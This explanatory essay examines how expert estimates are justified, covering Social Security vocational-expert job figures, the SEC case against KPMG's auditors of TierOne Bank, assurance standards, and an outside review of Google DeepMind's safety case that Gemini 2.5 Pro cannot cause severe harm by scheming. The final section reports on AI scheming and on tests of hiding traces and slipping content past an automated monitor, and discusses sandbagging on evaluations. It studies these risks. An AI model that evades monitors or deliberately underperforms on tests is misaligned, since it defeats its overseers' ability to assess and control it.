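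A year later, in *Fetting v. Kijakazi* (St. Eve, 2023), the same court accepted an estimate much like the one in *Brace*. An expert had assigned 200,000 of the 925,000 jobs in a group of ten occupations to cleaners and housekeepers. He relied on more than 30 years of placing people in work, and explained that cleaners should make up a larger part of the group because many industries employ them. He had done no formal analysis to validate his estimates. The judges found his explanation clear enough, and also held that Fetting had lost the right to challenge the method because his lawyer questioned the expert without objecting to it.

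Fetting's expert was easier to follow than Brace's, and he had a sensible reason for putting cleaners above the equal share of 92,500. But "a larger portion" is just as consistent with 120,000 or 400,000 as with his figure of 200,000, so another expert could understand his method and still be unable to reproduce the number. In practice, the court requires experts to describe the kind of judgement they made but not to justify the number they chose.

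The Seventh Circuit's decision in *Kelly Chavez v. Martin J. O'Malley* (2024) is easier to defend because an explanation of the expert's method was available. The expert used a program called Job Browser Pro and could not recall its weighting formula, but she had a summary in front of her and offered to read it out. Chavez's lawyer did not take up the offer and moved on to another subject. A public document also described the method. The judges held that an expert need not explain the formula behind an accepted source.

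The Seventh Circuit went further in *Donald Thorpe v. Frank Bisignano* (2025). An expert had estimated 145,000 jobs, and the claimant's lawyer neither asked about her method nor objected. That was enough to defeat the appeal, as it might have been in an English civil court after *Griffiths*. But the judges also said the estimate was reliable, because both sides had accepted the expert's qualifications, her testimony matched the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and she had drawn on her experience. The dictionary contains no job numbers, so matching it can't support a figure of 145,000. The other two reasons concern the expert rather than her estimate.

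### When claimants bring their own figures

Claimants have had more success when they produced numbers that contradicted the expert's. Daniele Powley, who has multiple sclerosis, submitted 91 pages of evidence after her hearing. The Ninth Circuit's *Powley v. Bisignano* (2026) sets out the disagreement:

| Job | Expert's estimate | Expert's source | Claimant's figure | Claimant's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
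| Eyeglass assembler | 39,425 | Business directory | 27 | Job Browser Pro |
| Jewellery preparer | 24,700 | SkillTRAN | None listed | Job Browser Pro |
| Fishing equipment assembler | 14,700 | SkillTRAN | 19 | Job Browser Pro |

SkillTRAN makes Job Browser Pro, so for two of the jobs both sides relied on the same company's data. For the third, Powley also found census figures showing that the entire optical industry had 24,910 positions in 2014, fewer than the 39,425 the expert had estimated for a single job within it.

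The administrative law judge preferred the expert because of his 30 years of experience. The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision in March 2026 because that experience did not explain why two people looked up the same job and got 14,700 and 19. Powley's figures might also be wrong, since the software has to estimate too. But a disagreement of more than 700-fold shows that the "even with a large margin of error" argument in *Brace* gave little protection against error.

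A claimant who offers alternative job figures has to do so carefully. In Boonthong's case, the Ninth Circuit (2025) disregarded her figures because her lawyer had not shown that they replicated the expert's method. *Powley* treats replication as one factor rather than a strict requirement, provided that the claimant uses sources the agency often relies on. Even so, a claimant can replicate a software search but not O'Callaghan's private surveys. A claimant can therefore contradict an expert who names a public source, but usually not one who relies on secret data.

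### What the agency now asks of its experts

The Social Security Administration's current guidance is *SSR 24-3p*, a ruling that took effect on 6 January 2025. The previous ruling required administrative law judges to identify and resolve conflicts between an expert's evidence and the dictionary. The agency dropped this requirement because it took time, led courts to return cases unnecessarily, and discouraged experts from using newer sources.

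The agency now expects experts to name their sources and, where applicable, explain their "general approach" to estimating job numbers. If an expert gives no explanation, the administrative law judge should ask for one. But the agency says a more detailed inquiry "is not usually required", because the experts are impartial and qualified. It expects a claimant's representative to raise any challenge at the hearing.

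In the ruling's model answer, an expert identifies a group of 3,325,050 fast food and counter workers, which covers six job titles in the dictionary. She says that one of them, fast-foods worker, is more common than the other five, and assigns it 1,300,000 jobs. She bases this on her training, experience, observation and familiarity with the job market estimates.

If the six titles had equal shares, each would have about 554,000 jobs. If fast-foods worker is the most common of the six, it must have more than that, but the true number could be 600,000 or 3 million. The model answer doesn't explain why the expert chose 39% of the group. The agency's example of a satisfactory explanation therefore reaches only the second degree. It is more intelligible than the testimony in *Brace*, because a claimant learns the group total and the other titles and can argue about the share.

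The agency has a practical defence, since it processes millions of cases a year and can't hold a statistical inquiry in each. *Piemonte's Perspective*, a column for claimants' representatives, complains that the ruling implicitly tells judges to stop all but superficial questioning, and urges representatives to learn the data well enough to cross-examine. Claimants without a representative are worse off. A written summary of each expert's usual method, which the separate opinion in *Ruenger* suggested, would help them and take little hearing time, because the expert could reuse it.

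### When a regulator adopts the figure

An agency that relies on an expert's figure must also justify its own decision. The Supreme Court set out this duty in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, then withdrew the requirement before it took effect. Carmakers planned to install detachable belts, and the agency doubted that enough people would use them. The justices held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The road safety agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Uncertainty did not excuse it from explaining its choice, and judges could not supply reasons that the agency had not given.

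The same month, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court upheld a much bolder prediction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation into the environment. The justices said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But the commission had openly discussed the uncertainties and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as that all the volatile material in the fuel would escape before the repository was sealed.

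*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened this deference. It concerned a federal board's decision not to examine more fully the environmental effects of oil drilling and refining that an 88-mile railway in Utah might encourage. The Supreme Court told judges not to micromanage such choices, but it still required the agency's action to be "reasonable and reasonably explained". The board had published an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages, so the case gives little support to an agency that offers a number without an explanation.

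Suppose a regulator approves the solvent tank, and its only stated reason is that the company's engineer rated the risk "low". If neighbours challenge the approval, the regulator has to connect the facts to its decision, but the engineer gave it no facts. A court's deference to technical judgement doesn't help much, because nobody at the regulator made a technical judgement. The regulator's lawyers also can't use the valve tests to defend the approval in court if the regulator never considered them.

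The regulator could avoid this without publishing the tests. It could read them in confidence and explain why they justify a lower score, or it could point to the engineer's record on similar tanks. Or it could show that the tank would be acceptable even if the formula's original "medium" were right, so the approval wouldn't depend on her rating.

The regulator should also not use the reviewing court's standard for its own decisions. Social Security judges must decide whether a fact is more likely true than not, as *SSR 24-3p* notes, while a reviewing court asks only whether a reasonable person could have accepted the evidence. *Biestek* therefore does not require an administrative law judge to believe an expert who withholds her data. A court might also have upheld the nuclear licensing board's decision if the board had accepted the 95% pilot-avoidance figure instead of rejecting it.

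When an agency loses, the court usually sends the case back instead of deciding it for the other side. Brace, for example, won a new hearing rather than benefits. Powley first applied in October 2014, and her claim returned to the agency in 2026 after two hearings and two rounds in the federal courts. The agency still has to explain the estimate of 39,425 eyeglass assembler jobs.

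## Management's estimates and the auditors of TierOne Bank

A disability claimant may get only a few minutes to question an expert's job numbers, but an auditor can ask for the underlying records, spend days on them and refuse to approve the accounts. In March 2009 KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved the 2008 accounts of TierOne, a Nebraska bank. The accounts depended on dozens of property values, and management had recorded no reasons for many of the judgements behind them. Regulators closed the bank in June 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial reporting by American public companies, later spent almost six years on a case against the two KPMG auditors in charge, John Aesoph and Darren Bennett.

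### The allowance and the old appraisals

A bank counts its loans as assets, but some borrowers won't repay. The bank estimates its losses on the loans and deducts this estimate, called the loan-loss allowance, from their value. Raising the allowance reduces the bank's profit and therefore its capital, which protects depositors from the bank's losses.

TierOne had long lent in Nebraska, Iowa and Kansas. Between 2002 and 2005 it opened or bought nine offices in other states, including Nevada, Arizona and Florida, to lend to builders and land developers. Property prices there collapsed in 2008. The SEC's *Corrected Opinion of the Commission* (2016) puts the bank's impaired loans, meaning those it would probably not collect in full, at $186 million by the end of that year. For most of them, the bank could recover its money only by seizing and selling the property. TierOne therefore calculated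 the loss on each loan roughly as follows, with a further allowance for the months a sale would take:

loss = loan's value on the books − (estimated property value − cost of selling)

Suppose the bank had a $10 million loan secured by land near Las Vegas that an appraiser valued at $11 million in June 2008, and selling the land would cost $1 million. At that value, the loss is zero. But the median price of an existing house in the area fell by 10.4% in the third quarter and 13.5% in the fourth, or 22.5% over the half-year. If the land fell by as much, it was worth about $8.5 million in December, and the bank should have recorded a loss of about $2.5 million after selling costs.

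TierOne's lending policy recognised that an appraisal might stay valid for only a few months in a fast-moving market. Once an appraisal was no longer valid, management had to order a new one or adjust the old one. According to the SEC (2018), an informal committee at the bank decided whether to discount an appraisal and by how much, and it did not record its reasons.

Anyone could check the subtraction, and the appraisals existed, but the decision to use a spring appraisal unchanged in December reached only the first degree of explanation. This kind of judgement is even easier to miss than the tank engineer's, because leaving a number alone produces no change that someone might ask about.

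### What depended on the property values

In October 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision, the bank's main regulator, reported that TierOne's condition was deteriorating. The agency raised the bank's minimum core capital ratio from 4% to 8.5%. At the end of the year TierOne met that requirement with only $12.4 million to spare, so management had a strong incentive to overvalue the property securing its bad loans.

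Aesoph, the partner in charge of the audit, and Bennett, its senior manager, identified a high risk of error and fraud in these values. They treated any misstatement above $1.9 million as material, meaning large enough to matter to investors.

The SEC identified 34 loans, totalling $54.2 million, for which TierOne had used old appraisals without discounting them. An extra loss of 3.5% on those loans would have been material, and a loss of about 23% would have used up the core capital cushion, ignoring tax. The outcome was therefore very sensitive to an unexplained judgement about whether to discount the appraisals.

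### What was in the audit file

TierOne had filled in 54 valuation templates, most covering all of one borrower's loans. The auditors reviewed every one and objected to none of the values. Much of their work was what auditors call "ticking and tying", which meant redoing the arithmetic and checking each figure against its source document. These checks would have caught typing errors but not outdated appraisals.

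A memo in the file described the other procedures. The auditors treated an appraisal as current if it was less than a year old. For older ones, they asked management whether it had applied a discount and, if not, why not. The memo concluded that the valuations appeared reasonable because "market conditions have not materially deteriorated" since the auditors' reviews earlier in the year. House prices in parts of Nevada and Arizona had fallen by more than 30% in 2008, and both men later conceded that the memo's sentence about market conditions made no sense.

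The SEC's *Initial Decision* (2014), written by the administrative law judge who heard the evidence, examines individual templates. For one group of Florida loans, management had not discounted an appraisal from October 2007. The auditors noted that management thought a discount unnecessary based on "current information", but they did not record what that information was. In South Carolina, TierOne used appraisals from 2005 and 2006 and discounted them for unfinished building work but not for any fall in the market.

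The auditors also had to test the bank's internal controls. For the risk of overvaluation, they chose a control that only checked that TierOne obtained an appraisal when it first made a loan. They tested the loan committee's quarterly review partly by looking for signatures on the minutes. Those signatures gave little evidence about property values, just as the independent adviser's signature gave little evidence about the Nimrod's safety.

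### The auditors' defence

Aesoph and Bennett said they had asked the bank's controller, David Kellogg, why TierOne had not followed its own policy of discounting older appraisals in Nevada. By their account, he told them that the bank had already recognised losses of about 30% on its Nevada loans, in line with a fall of roughly 30% in the market. They said they had confirmed both figures, but the file mentioned neither the conversation nor the check. Neither side called Kellogg as a witness.

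The SEC found the explanation inadequate even if the conversation took place, because many of the losses related to earlier years. The percentage lost on a loan also measures something different from the percentage fall in property prices. If a bank lends $8 million on a property worth $10 million and the property loses 30% of its value, the bank loses $1 million before selling costs, or 12.5% of the loan. Two figures of 30% could match by coincidence. A statewide average also can't show whether a particular loan was valued realistically. In Arizona even the average figures didn't match, since TierOne recorded a 15% loss while prices in Phoenix fell by more than 34%.

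The auditors had a better argument about what "value" means. The accounting rule on fair value, FAS 157, defines it as the price a property would fetch in an orderly sale, and the market indices for 2008 included many forced sales. *Respondent Aesoph's Post-Hearing Reply Brief* argues that regulators cannot punish an accountant for applying accounting principles. The auditors' economist calculated that, excluding distressed sales, median house prices fell by 18% in Las Vegas and 19% in Phoenix during 2008. That halves the problem, but an 18% fall since the appraisal would still mean a loss of about $2 million on the invented Nevada loan.

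The judge did not decide whether forced sales belonged in the figures. She doubted that the argument had played any meaningful part in the audit, because neither the memo nor the templates mentioned FAS 157 and the auditors had not consulted any index that excluded forced sales. Bennett had also testified earlier that a current appraisal was the best indicator of fair value. Like the damages expert in *EcoFactor*, the auditors had to defend their conclusion with the reasons they had relied on at the time.

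The auditors also argued that an auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, not on each loan. The SEC accepted that the overall figure was what mattered, but that figure was a sum of individual estimates, so the auditors had to test enough of them.

Management had also deceived the auditors. KPMG learned in April 2010 that TierOne had withheld an internal analysis with higher loss estimates, and it withdrew its opinion and resigned. Two executives pleaded guilty to fraud, and a jury convicted a third, the chief executive, of conspiring to hide the bank's condition from regulators, shareholders and KPMG. The deception excuses the auditors for not knowing about the hidden analysis, but it does not explain why they accepted old appraisals when the templates they had showed the dates.

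### Sanctions that did not last

In June 2014 the judge suspended Aesoph from auditing public companies for one year and Bennett for six months. Both appealed, and so did the SEC's enforcement staff. On 5 August 2016 the commissioners found that the two had violated auditing standards when they tested the bank's controls and estimates, and when they failed to follow up on new information after the audit. They barred both men but allowed Aesoph to apply for reinstatement after three years and Bennett after two.

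Commissioner Michael Piwowar agreed that the auditors had acted improperly but dissented on the penalty, in an opinion reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Splits Over CPA Bars For PCAOB Audit* (2016). The enforcement staff had asked for suspensions of three and two years, which end automatically, whereas a barred auditor has to ask for reinstatement and the SEC may refuse.

In June 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Lucia v. SEC* that the agency had appointed its administrative law judges unconstitutionally. Six days later an appeals court set aside the 2016 decision because of that ruling. Aesoph then settled. In its order of 21 December 2018, the SEC again found improper professional conduct, which he neither admitted nor denied, and imposed no sanction.

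The 2016 opinion therefore has no legal force, although the appeal court did not reject its account of the evidence. The bank's later losses are weaker evidence against the auditors than they appear. TierOne recorded at least $120 million in further losses after it obtained new appraisals in 2009. Property prices were still falling, so nobody can say how much of that sum belonged in the 2008 accounts.

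### How an auditor now tests an estimate

The PCAOB's *AS 2501* is the current American standard for auditing estimates. It replaced three older standards for audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, as the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID 19 Environment* (2020) explains. Many other countries use ISA 540 (Revised), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Both standards allow an auditor to use one or more of three approaches, which the older American rules had also offered:

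1. Test how the company made the estimate. The auditor checks whether the method suits the purpose, whether the data are accurate and complete, and whether the company had a reasonable basis for its important assumptions. At TierOne, the assumption to test was that a spring appraisal still held in December. The auditors chose this approach, but they checked the arithmetic far more thoroughly than the assumption.
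2. Form an independent estimate and compare it with the company's. The SEC's economist did this after the event by adjusting TierOne's appraisals with local price indices. Under ISA 540, an auditor who uses a range may include only amounts that the evidence supports, so a wide range is not a way to make the company's figure acceptable.
3. Look at what happened later. For one Arizona loan, the auditors noted that the property had sold in January 2009 for close to its appraised value. That was good evidence, and it was the only loan among the 34 for which the SEC found any recorded support for not discounting the appraisal.

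ISA 540 adds a requirement that would have been useful at TierOne. If management has not properly understood or dealt with the uncertainty in an estimate, the auditor must ask it to do so. If the response is still inadequate, the auditor must, as far as practicable, develop an independent figure or range.

Under either standard, the auditor must also look for bias across the estimates as a group. Even if each estimate is just about defensible, the auditor should be suspicious if they all favour the company. The auditor also compares earlier estimates with later outcomes. When TierOne did obtain new appraisals, they were typically well below the values it had used the previous quarter. Some decline was inevitable in a falling market, but repeated large declines suggested that management was adjusting its estimates too little or too late.

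Finally, the PCAOB requires the auditor to keep a file that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. This file reaches the fourth degree of explanation, but normally only the firm and its inspectors see it. Investors read a short opinion, although American audit reports now generally also describe the hardest judgements, known as critical audit matters, and how the auditor dealt with them.

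### Why management's word is not enough

Auditors must obtain a signed letter in which management confirms its responsibility for the accounts and makes specific statements about them. TierOne's managers signed one accepting responsibility for the bank's fair value measurements. Under the standards then in force, such statements "are not a substitute" for audit procedures, and the same is true under today's rules.

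Honest managers sign the representation letter because they believe their figures, and dishonest managers sign it because a refusal would expose them. If 99% of managers with sound estimates sign and 97% of managers with bad ones do, the likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so a signature is almost no evidence that the estimates are sound. A refusal is much stronger evidence that they are bad, since managers with bad estimates would refuse three times as often. A refusal also normally prevents the auditor from giving a clean opinion.

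Aesoph learned in spring 2009 that TierOne had received two new Nevada appraisals in January and February, before he signed the audit opinion. They reduced the estimated property values by 29% and 40%, and the bank recorded another $3.6 million in losses, almost twice the materiality threshold. He said he saw no need to investigate because management had told him before he signed that no new appraisals affected the 2008 accounts, but the appraisals were a reason to doubt that assurance.

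### When someone brings in a specialist

If the company hired the specialist, as TierOne hired its property appraisers, the auditor assesses the specialist's skill and relationship to the company as well as the work itself. A qualified, independent appraiser may still have valued the land eight months too early.

An auditor who lacks the necessary knowledge may use a specialist of their own. The two must agree on what the specialist will do, and the auditor must evaluate the result and remains responsible for the conclusion. KPMG's use of a specialist in the TierOne audit was also flawed. In the memo, the auditors relied partly on loan reviews by Sandra Washek, a KPMG credit specialist, to judge what the borrowers' property was worth. The SEC judge noted that she had assessed how risky the borrowers were, not the value of their property. Washek had also warned that TierOne was not ordering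 new appraisals on weak loans and that the property might be overvalued, but the auditors did not resolve the problem.

### A model's figure plus a judgemental addition

Banks now have to estimate the losses they expect in the future, as well as those that have probably already occurred, so they rely more on statistical models. Managers often use their judgement to add an amount for something the models leave out. American banks usually call this a qualitative adjustment, and banks elsewhere call it an overlay.

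A hypothetical bank has lent $120 million to hotels in one town. Its model predicts that 5% of the loans will default and that the bank will lose 40% of each defaulted loan, so the expected loss is $2.4 million. Then the town's largest employer announces that it will close. The model uses national unemployment and does not account for the closure. Management expects 10% of the loans to default and the bank to lose 50% of each, for an expected loss of $6 million, so it adds $3.6 million to the model's figure.

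An entry that said "overlay for economic uncertainty: $3.6 million" would tell an auditor almost nothing, because the same words could accompany $1 million or $8 million. To support the addition, management needs evidence for each part of it:

| What management assumes | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model does not already include the closure | A list of the model's inputs, and a test run with higher local unemployment |
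| The closure affects these loans | Each hotel's address and the share of its bookings that come from the employer |
| Defaults will rise from 5% to 10% | The bank's own records after a similar closure, and the number of hotels already behind on payments |
| The loss on each default will rise from 40% to 50% | Recent hotel sales and new appraisals |

Separating the parts lets the auditor accept some of the addition and reject the rest. The higher default rate accounts for $2.4 million of it, and the higher loss on each default for the other $1.2 million. If the bank's records support the higher default rate but recent sales show no fall in hotel prices, the evidence supports a figure of at most $4.8 million, and the auditor treats the remaining $1.2 million as a misstatement. If the materiality threshold is $1 million, the bank has to correct the misstatement to get a clean opinion.

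Setting aside too much, as the bank does in this example, can also mislead investors, because the bank can release the excess in a bad year and make its profits look steadier than they are. The auditor should therefore ask what would lead management to remove the addition. Once the bank updates its model to include local unemployment, keeping the whole $3.6 million would count the closure twice.

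### Assurance on claims that are not financial

Companies also ask accountants to check statements outside the accounts, for example about carbon emissions or workplace safety. The main international standard for this work is ISAE 3000 (Revised), though a newer one, ISSA 5000, covers sustainability reports for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

Financial accounts follow detailed rules for measuring a loan or a building, but a company that says its tank has a "low" risk of fire may have no such rules. ISAE 3000 therefore requires suitable criteria before the work begins. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's readers must have access to them. "Low" alone would not meet these requirements, but "less than one overfill fire in 10,000 years, calculated by the attached method" could, if the method covers all the important causes. Anyone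 auditing an AI developer's risk claims needs such criteria too.

The accountant then provides one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as "the risk rating complies with the criteria in all material respects". For limited assurance, they do less work, often relying more on questions to staff and comparisons between figures, and conclude only that they found nothing to suggest the rating is materially wrong.

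A limited assurance conclusion is informative only to the extent that the work would have uncovered a problem. Suppose reasonable assurance procedures would detect 90% of seriously wrong ratings and limited assurance procedures 50%, with no false alarms. If 20% of ratings are seriously wrong, a clean report lowers the chance that a rating is seriously wrong to about 2% under reasonable assurance and 11% under limited assurance. ISAE 3000 requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done and state that it was less extensive than for reasonable assurance, so that readers can take this into account.

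The valve manufacturer might refuse to show even the accountant tests that the rating depends on. The accountant then looks for other evidence, such as the site's maintenance logs. If that is insufficient, the accountant must not give a clean conclusion, however good the manufacturer's reason for secrecy. If the missing evidence could matter but affects only part of the subject, the accountant gives a qualified conclusion that identifies the exception. If it could undermine the whole statement, the accountant declines to give any conclusion, or withdraws where the law allows. A company that expects this may prefer not to commission the report, which would leave its customers with only an unexplained rating of "low".

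## The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Six people reviewed a safety case in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers had to rely mostly on what the company had published, whereas an accountant checking a company's risk claims can ask for the records behind them. Google DeepMind had released its tests for anyone to run, but the tests supported the conclusion only if two other premises were true, and those premises rested mostly on judgement.

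### The argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and colleagues published the safety case in 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They did not try to show that Gemini's aims matched its developers' intentions. They argued that even if Gemini were misaligned, meaning that its aims did not match, it lacked the ability to do severe harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two branches:

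1. A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness is knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these two abilities.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. The evidence for the second statement was a set of 16 tests, five of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something subversive and then remove the traces, and in another it had to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. In nine of the situational awareness tests, the model could finish its task only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file.

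For the first statement, Phuong and colleagues cited "expert consensus" that a model would need situational awareness. They based the need for stealth on the premise that humans "subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." If ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees, it should also stop any model less stealthy than those employees. Phuong and colleagues labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples".

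### The reviewers and their method

The reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. Mary Phuong clarified what the top claim meant before they started, and Google DeepMind could comment on a draft. The reviewers had less contact with Google DeepMind than METR, an evaluation organisation, had with Anthropic when reviewing that company's risk reports. Some had never worked on a safety case before.

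The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, had developed with John Rushby. It adds side-claims, which justify each step of an argument, to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt some part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of defeater.

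For the solvent tank, the claim might be that the valve rarely sticks, and the evidence might be the manufacturer's tests. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, for example with a maintenance log showing that the valve stuck twice last year. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, perhaps because the manufacturer used a faulty gauge. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim. If the manufacturer tested the valve with water, the results could be accurate but provide little evidence of how the valve behaves with a solvent.

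The developer has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision. One of the inventors of this demanding standard helped apply it in this review.

Some of the reviewers' objections were about the argument's form. For example, the second branch claimed that Gemini lacked one ability or the other, and the reviewers wanted the company to show that it lacked both. But if severe harm requires both abilities, showing that one is missing is enough, so the objection matters only if the first branch is wrong.

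### The two premises that rested on judgement

The "expert consensus" consisted of a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. Cotra's report describes how a model might deceive its overseers by reasoning about its own training. The other paper also discusses failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting a flaw in its reward. Neither work establishes that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm. Two works that discuss a danger also can't show how many experts agree about where it begins, which a survey or structured elicitation could have shown.

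The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, case studies or other empirical evidence for the premise about human oversight. Phuong and colleagues describe elsewhere three ways a model might do harm, by sabotaging code, research or decisions. But their only support for the premise is a short paragraph saying that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company. The reviewers called this an "intuitive analogy". The analogy assumes that companies will watch AI systems as closely as they watch employees, although Phuong and colleagues warned that companies might not.

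The degree of explanation therefore varies within a single safety case. The tests come close to the fourth degree because others can run them, although Phuong and colleagues described some of their thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". "Expert consensus" reaches only the second degree, since a reader can look up the sources but can't see how they lead to the word "basic". The oversight premise is nearest to the third, because it comes with a reason but no data, and nobody outside the company knows whether any data existed.

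### How strong the counter-examples are

The reviewers looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

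Phuong and colleagues had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that, so it isn't a counter-example under the reviewers' definition. The CrowdStrike incident is a counter-example, and one is enough to refute a premise worded as "cannot".

The CrowdStrike outage is weaker evidence against the premise that the argument needs. CrowdStrike's staff made a mistake, while a scheming model would have to cause the damage on purpose. Very few faulty updates do so much harm, so the model would have to know which change to make, though that is mainly a matter of technical skill and access. The outage still shows that one bad change can pass a company's normal checks without anyone hiding anything, which weakens the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth.

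The reviewers mention the French bank Société Générale only in passing, but it may be their best example. In 2008 the bank lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders hid his positions from its controls. Google DeepMind could reply that he was unusually skilled at deception, but it would then have to say how it measures that skill.

Google DeepMind could also reply that it meant harms worse than any of these. In another 2025 paper, it defined severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. A higher threshold makes the premise harder to refute, but then the safety case offers no assurance against a $2 billion outage.

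Other routes to harm need neither ability. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, the assistant submits a risky change to a server's settings, and a colleague approves it. Google Cloud then fails under normal load. The scenario involves no scheming, so it is consistent with the argument in the body of the paper, but it contradicts the top claim in the paper's diagram, that the model "could not" cause any severe harm. The abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable".

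### What the reviewers could not assess

Phuong and colleagues wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment". The reviewers could not tell whether this meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. They also had no description of which teams would use Gemini, what it could access or who would check its work.

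The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or the whole system around it, including its memory and tools. Their own model of such a system had 11 components, and the company had tested only one of them. The other components could supply the missing abilities. For example, a prompt might reveal to the model where it is running, and a series of harmless-looking actions might add up to a harmful one that no monitor detects.

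A safety case in aviation or the car industry normally comes with a log of hazards, a target for each risk and an assessment of the risk that remains. Google DeepMind published none of these with the paper. The company may have them but not have published them, so the reviewers said only that they had no access to them.

It was also unclear whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment. The model card, the official summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro, cites the case, but Google DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision. If the company intended the case only as research, it had less reason to supply many of the missing documents.

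The reviewers did not assess their overall confidence in the top claim. Under Assurance 2.0, such an assessment is mainly useful once the argument is logically sound and its defeaters are dealt with, and neither was true here. The company had not stated its own confidence either, or said which parts it thought were weakest.

Phuong and colleagues had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters that the reviewers list, including that models act faster than people and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. But they did not estimate the risk that remained because of these defeaters or explain why it was acceptable.

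The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing an argument that others could inspect, called the tests thoughtful and said other developers should do the same. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to this company in particular. They report no response from Google DeepMind to the draft.

### What the test results were worth

Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the test results formally, using the comparison behind the likelihood ratio. In the main text they used five categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", instead of numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

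The reviewers found moderate confirmation that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on these particular tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in use. The results for situational awareness were the same. Nine of the 11 tests measured much the same thing, so they counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave the company's claim much support, and two others counted weakly against it.

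The two reviewers said the exercise had made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". As with the footwear examiner's "moderate", a reader can't tell how large a ratio each of their categories stands for. Unlike the examiner, they gave reasons for each judgement, which a reader can dispute even if the category is vague.

They also worried about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Suppose a model without an ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails 10% of the time if it tries. If the chance that a model has the ability is 20% before the test, a failure lowers it to under 3%. But if half of the models with the ability would fail on purpose, a failure lowers it only to about 13%.

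The reviewers faulted the safety case for offering no proof that Gemini had not sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on its tests. Nobody can be expected to prove that, but Google DeepMind could have used methods designed to bring out hidden abilities, or shown how its conclusion would change if sandbagging were likely.

### Carrying confidence from sub-claims to the top claim

Barrett and colleagues had tried to calculate confidence a year earlier, using part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline. This depended on three sub-claims, about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down, which they gave illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8.

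Assurance 2.0 offers two ways of combining these numbers. If we treat the side-claims as certain, they give:

- Product: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43. This assumes that the sub-claims are independent.
- Sum of doubts: 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30. This is the lowest value that the three probabilities allow, and it is exact only if no two sub-claims can be false together.

If the conditions that make one sub-claim false also tend to make the others false, confidence in the claim could be as high as 60%, the probability of the weakest sub-claim. So even if everyone agrees on the three sub-claims' probabilities, confidence in the claim could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

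Small doubts about each component also add up. The fragment had seven components, including side-claims, and each needed a probability of about 99.3% for the overall confidence to reach 95%. With 100 independent components, each would need about 99.95%. Few experts could justify a figure that precise for a judgement about future attacks.

The Gemini argument has a different structure because its second branch holds if Gemini lacks either the stealth or the situational awareness. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that it lacks the first and 80% confident that it lacks the second. If these are independent, the second branch is 98% likely to be true (1 − 0.1 × 0.2). If the reader is only 70% confident in the first branch, confidence in the whole argument is 0.7 × 0.98, or about 69%. Perfect tests would raise this to 70%, while conclusive evidence for the first branch would raise it to 98%. On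 these invented numbers, the company should have spent its next month on threat modelling rather than more tests.

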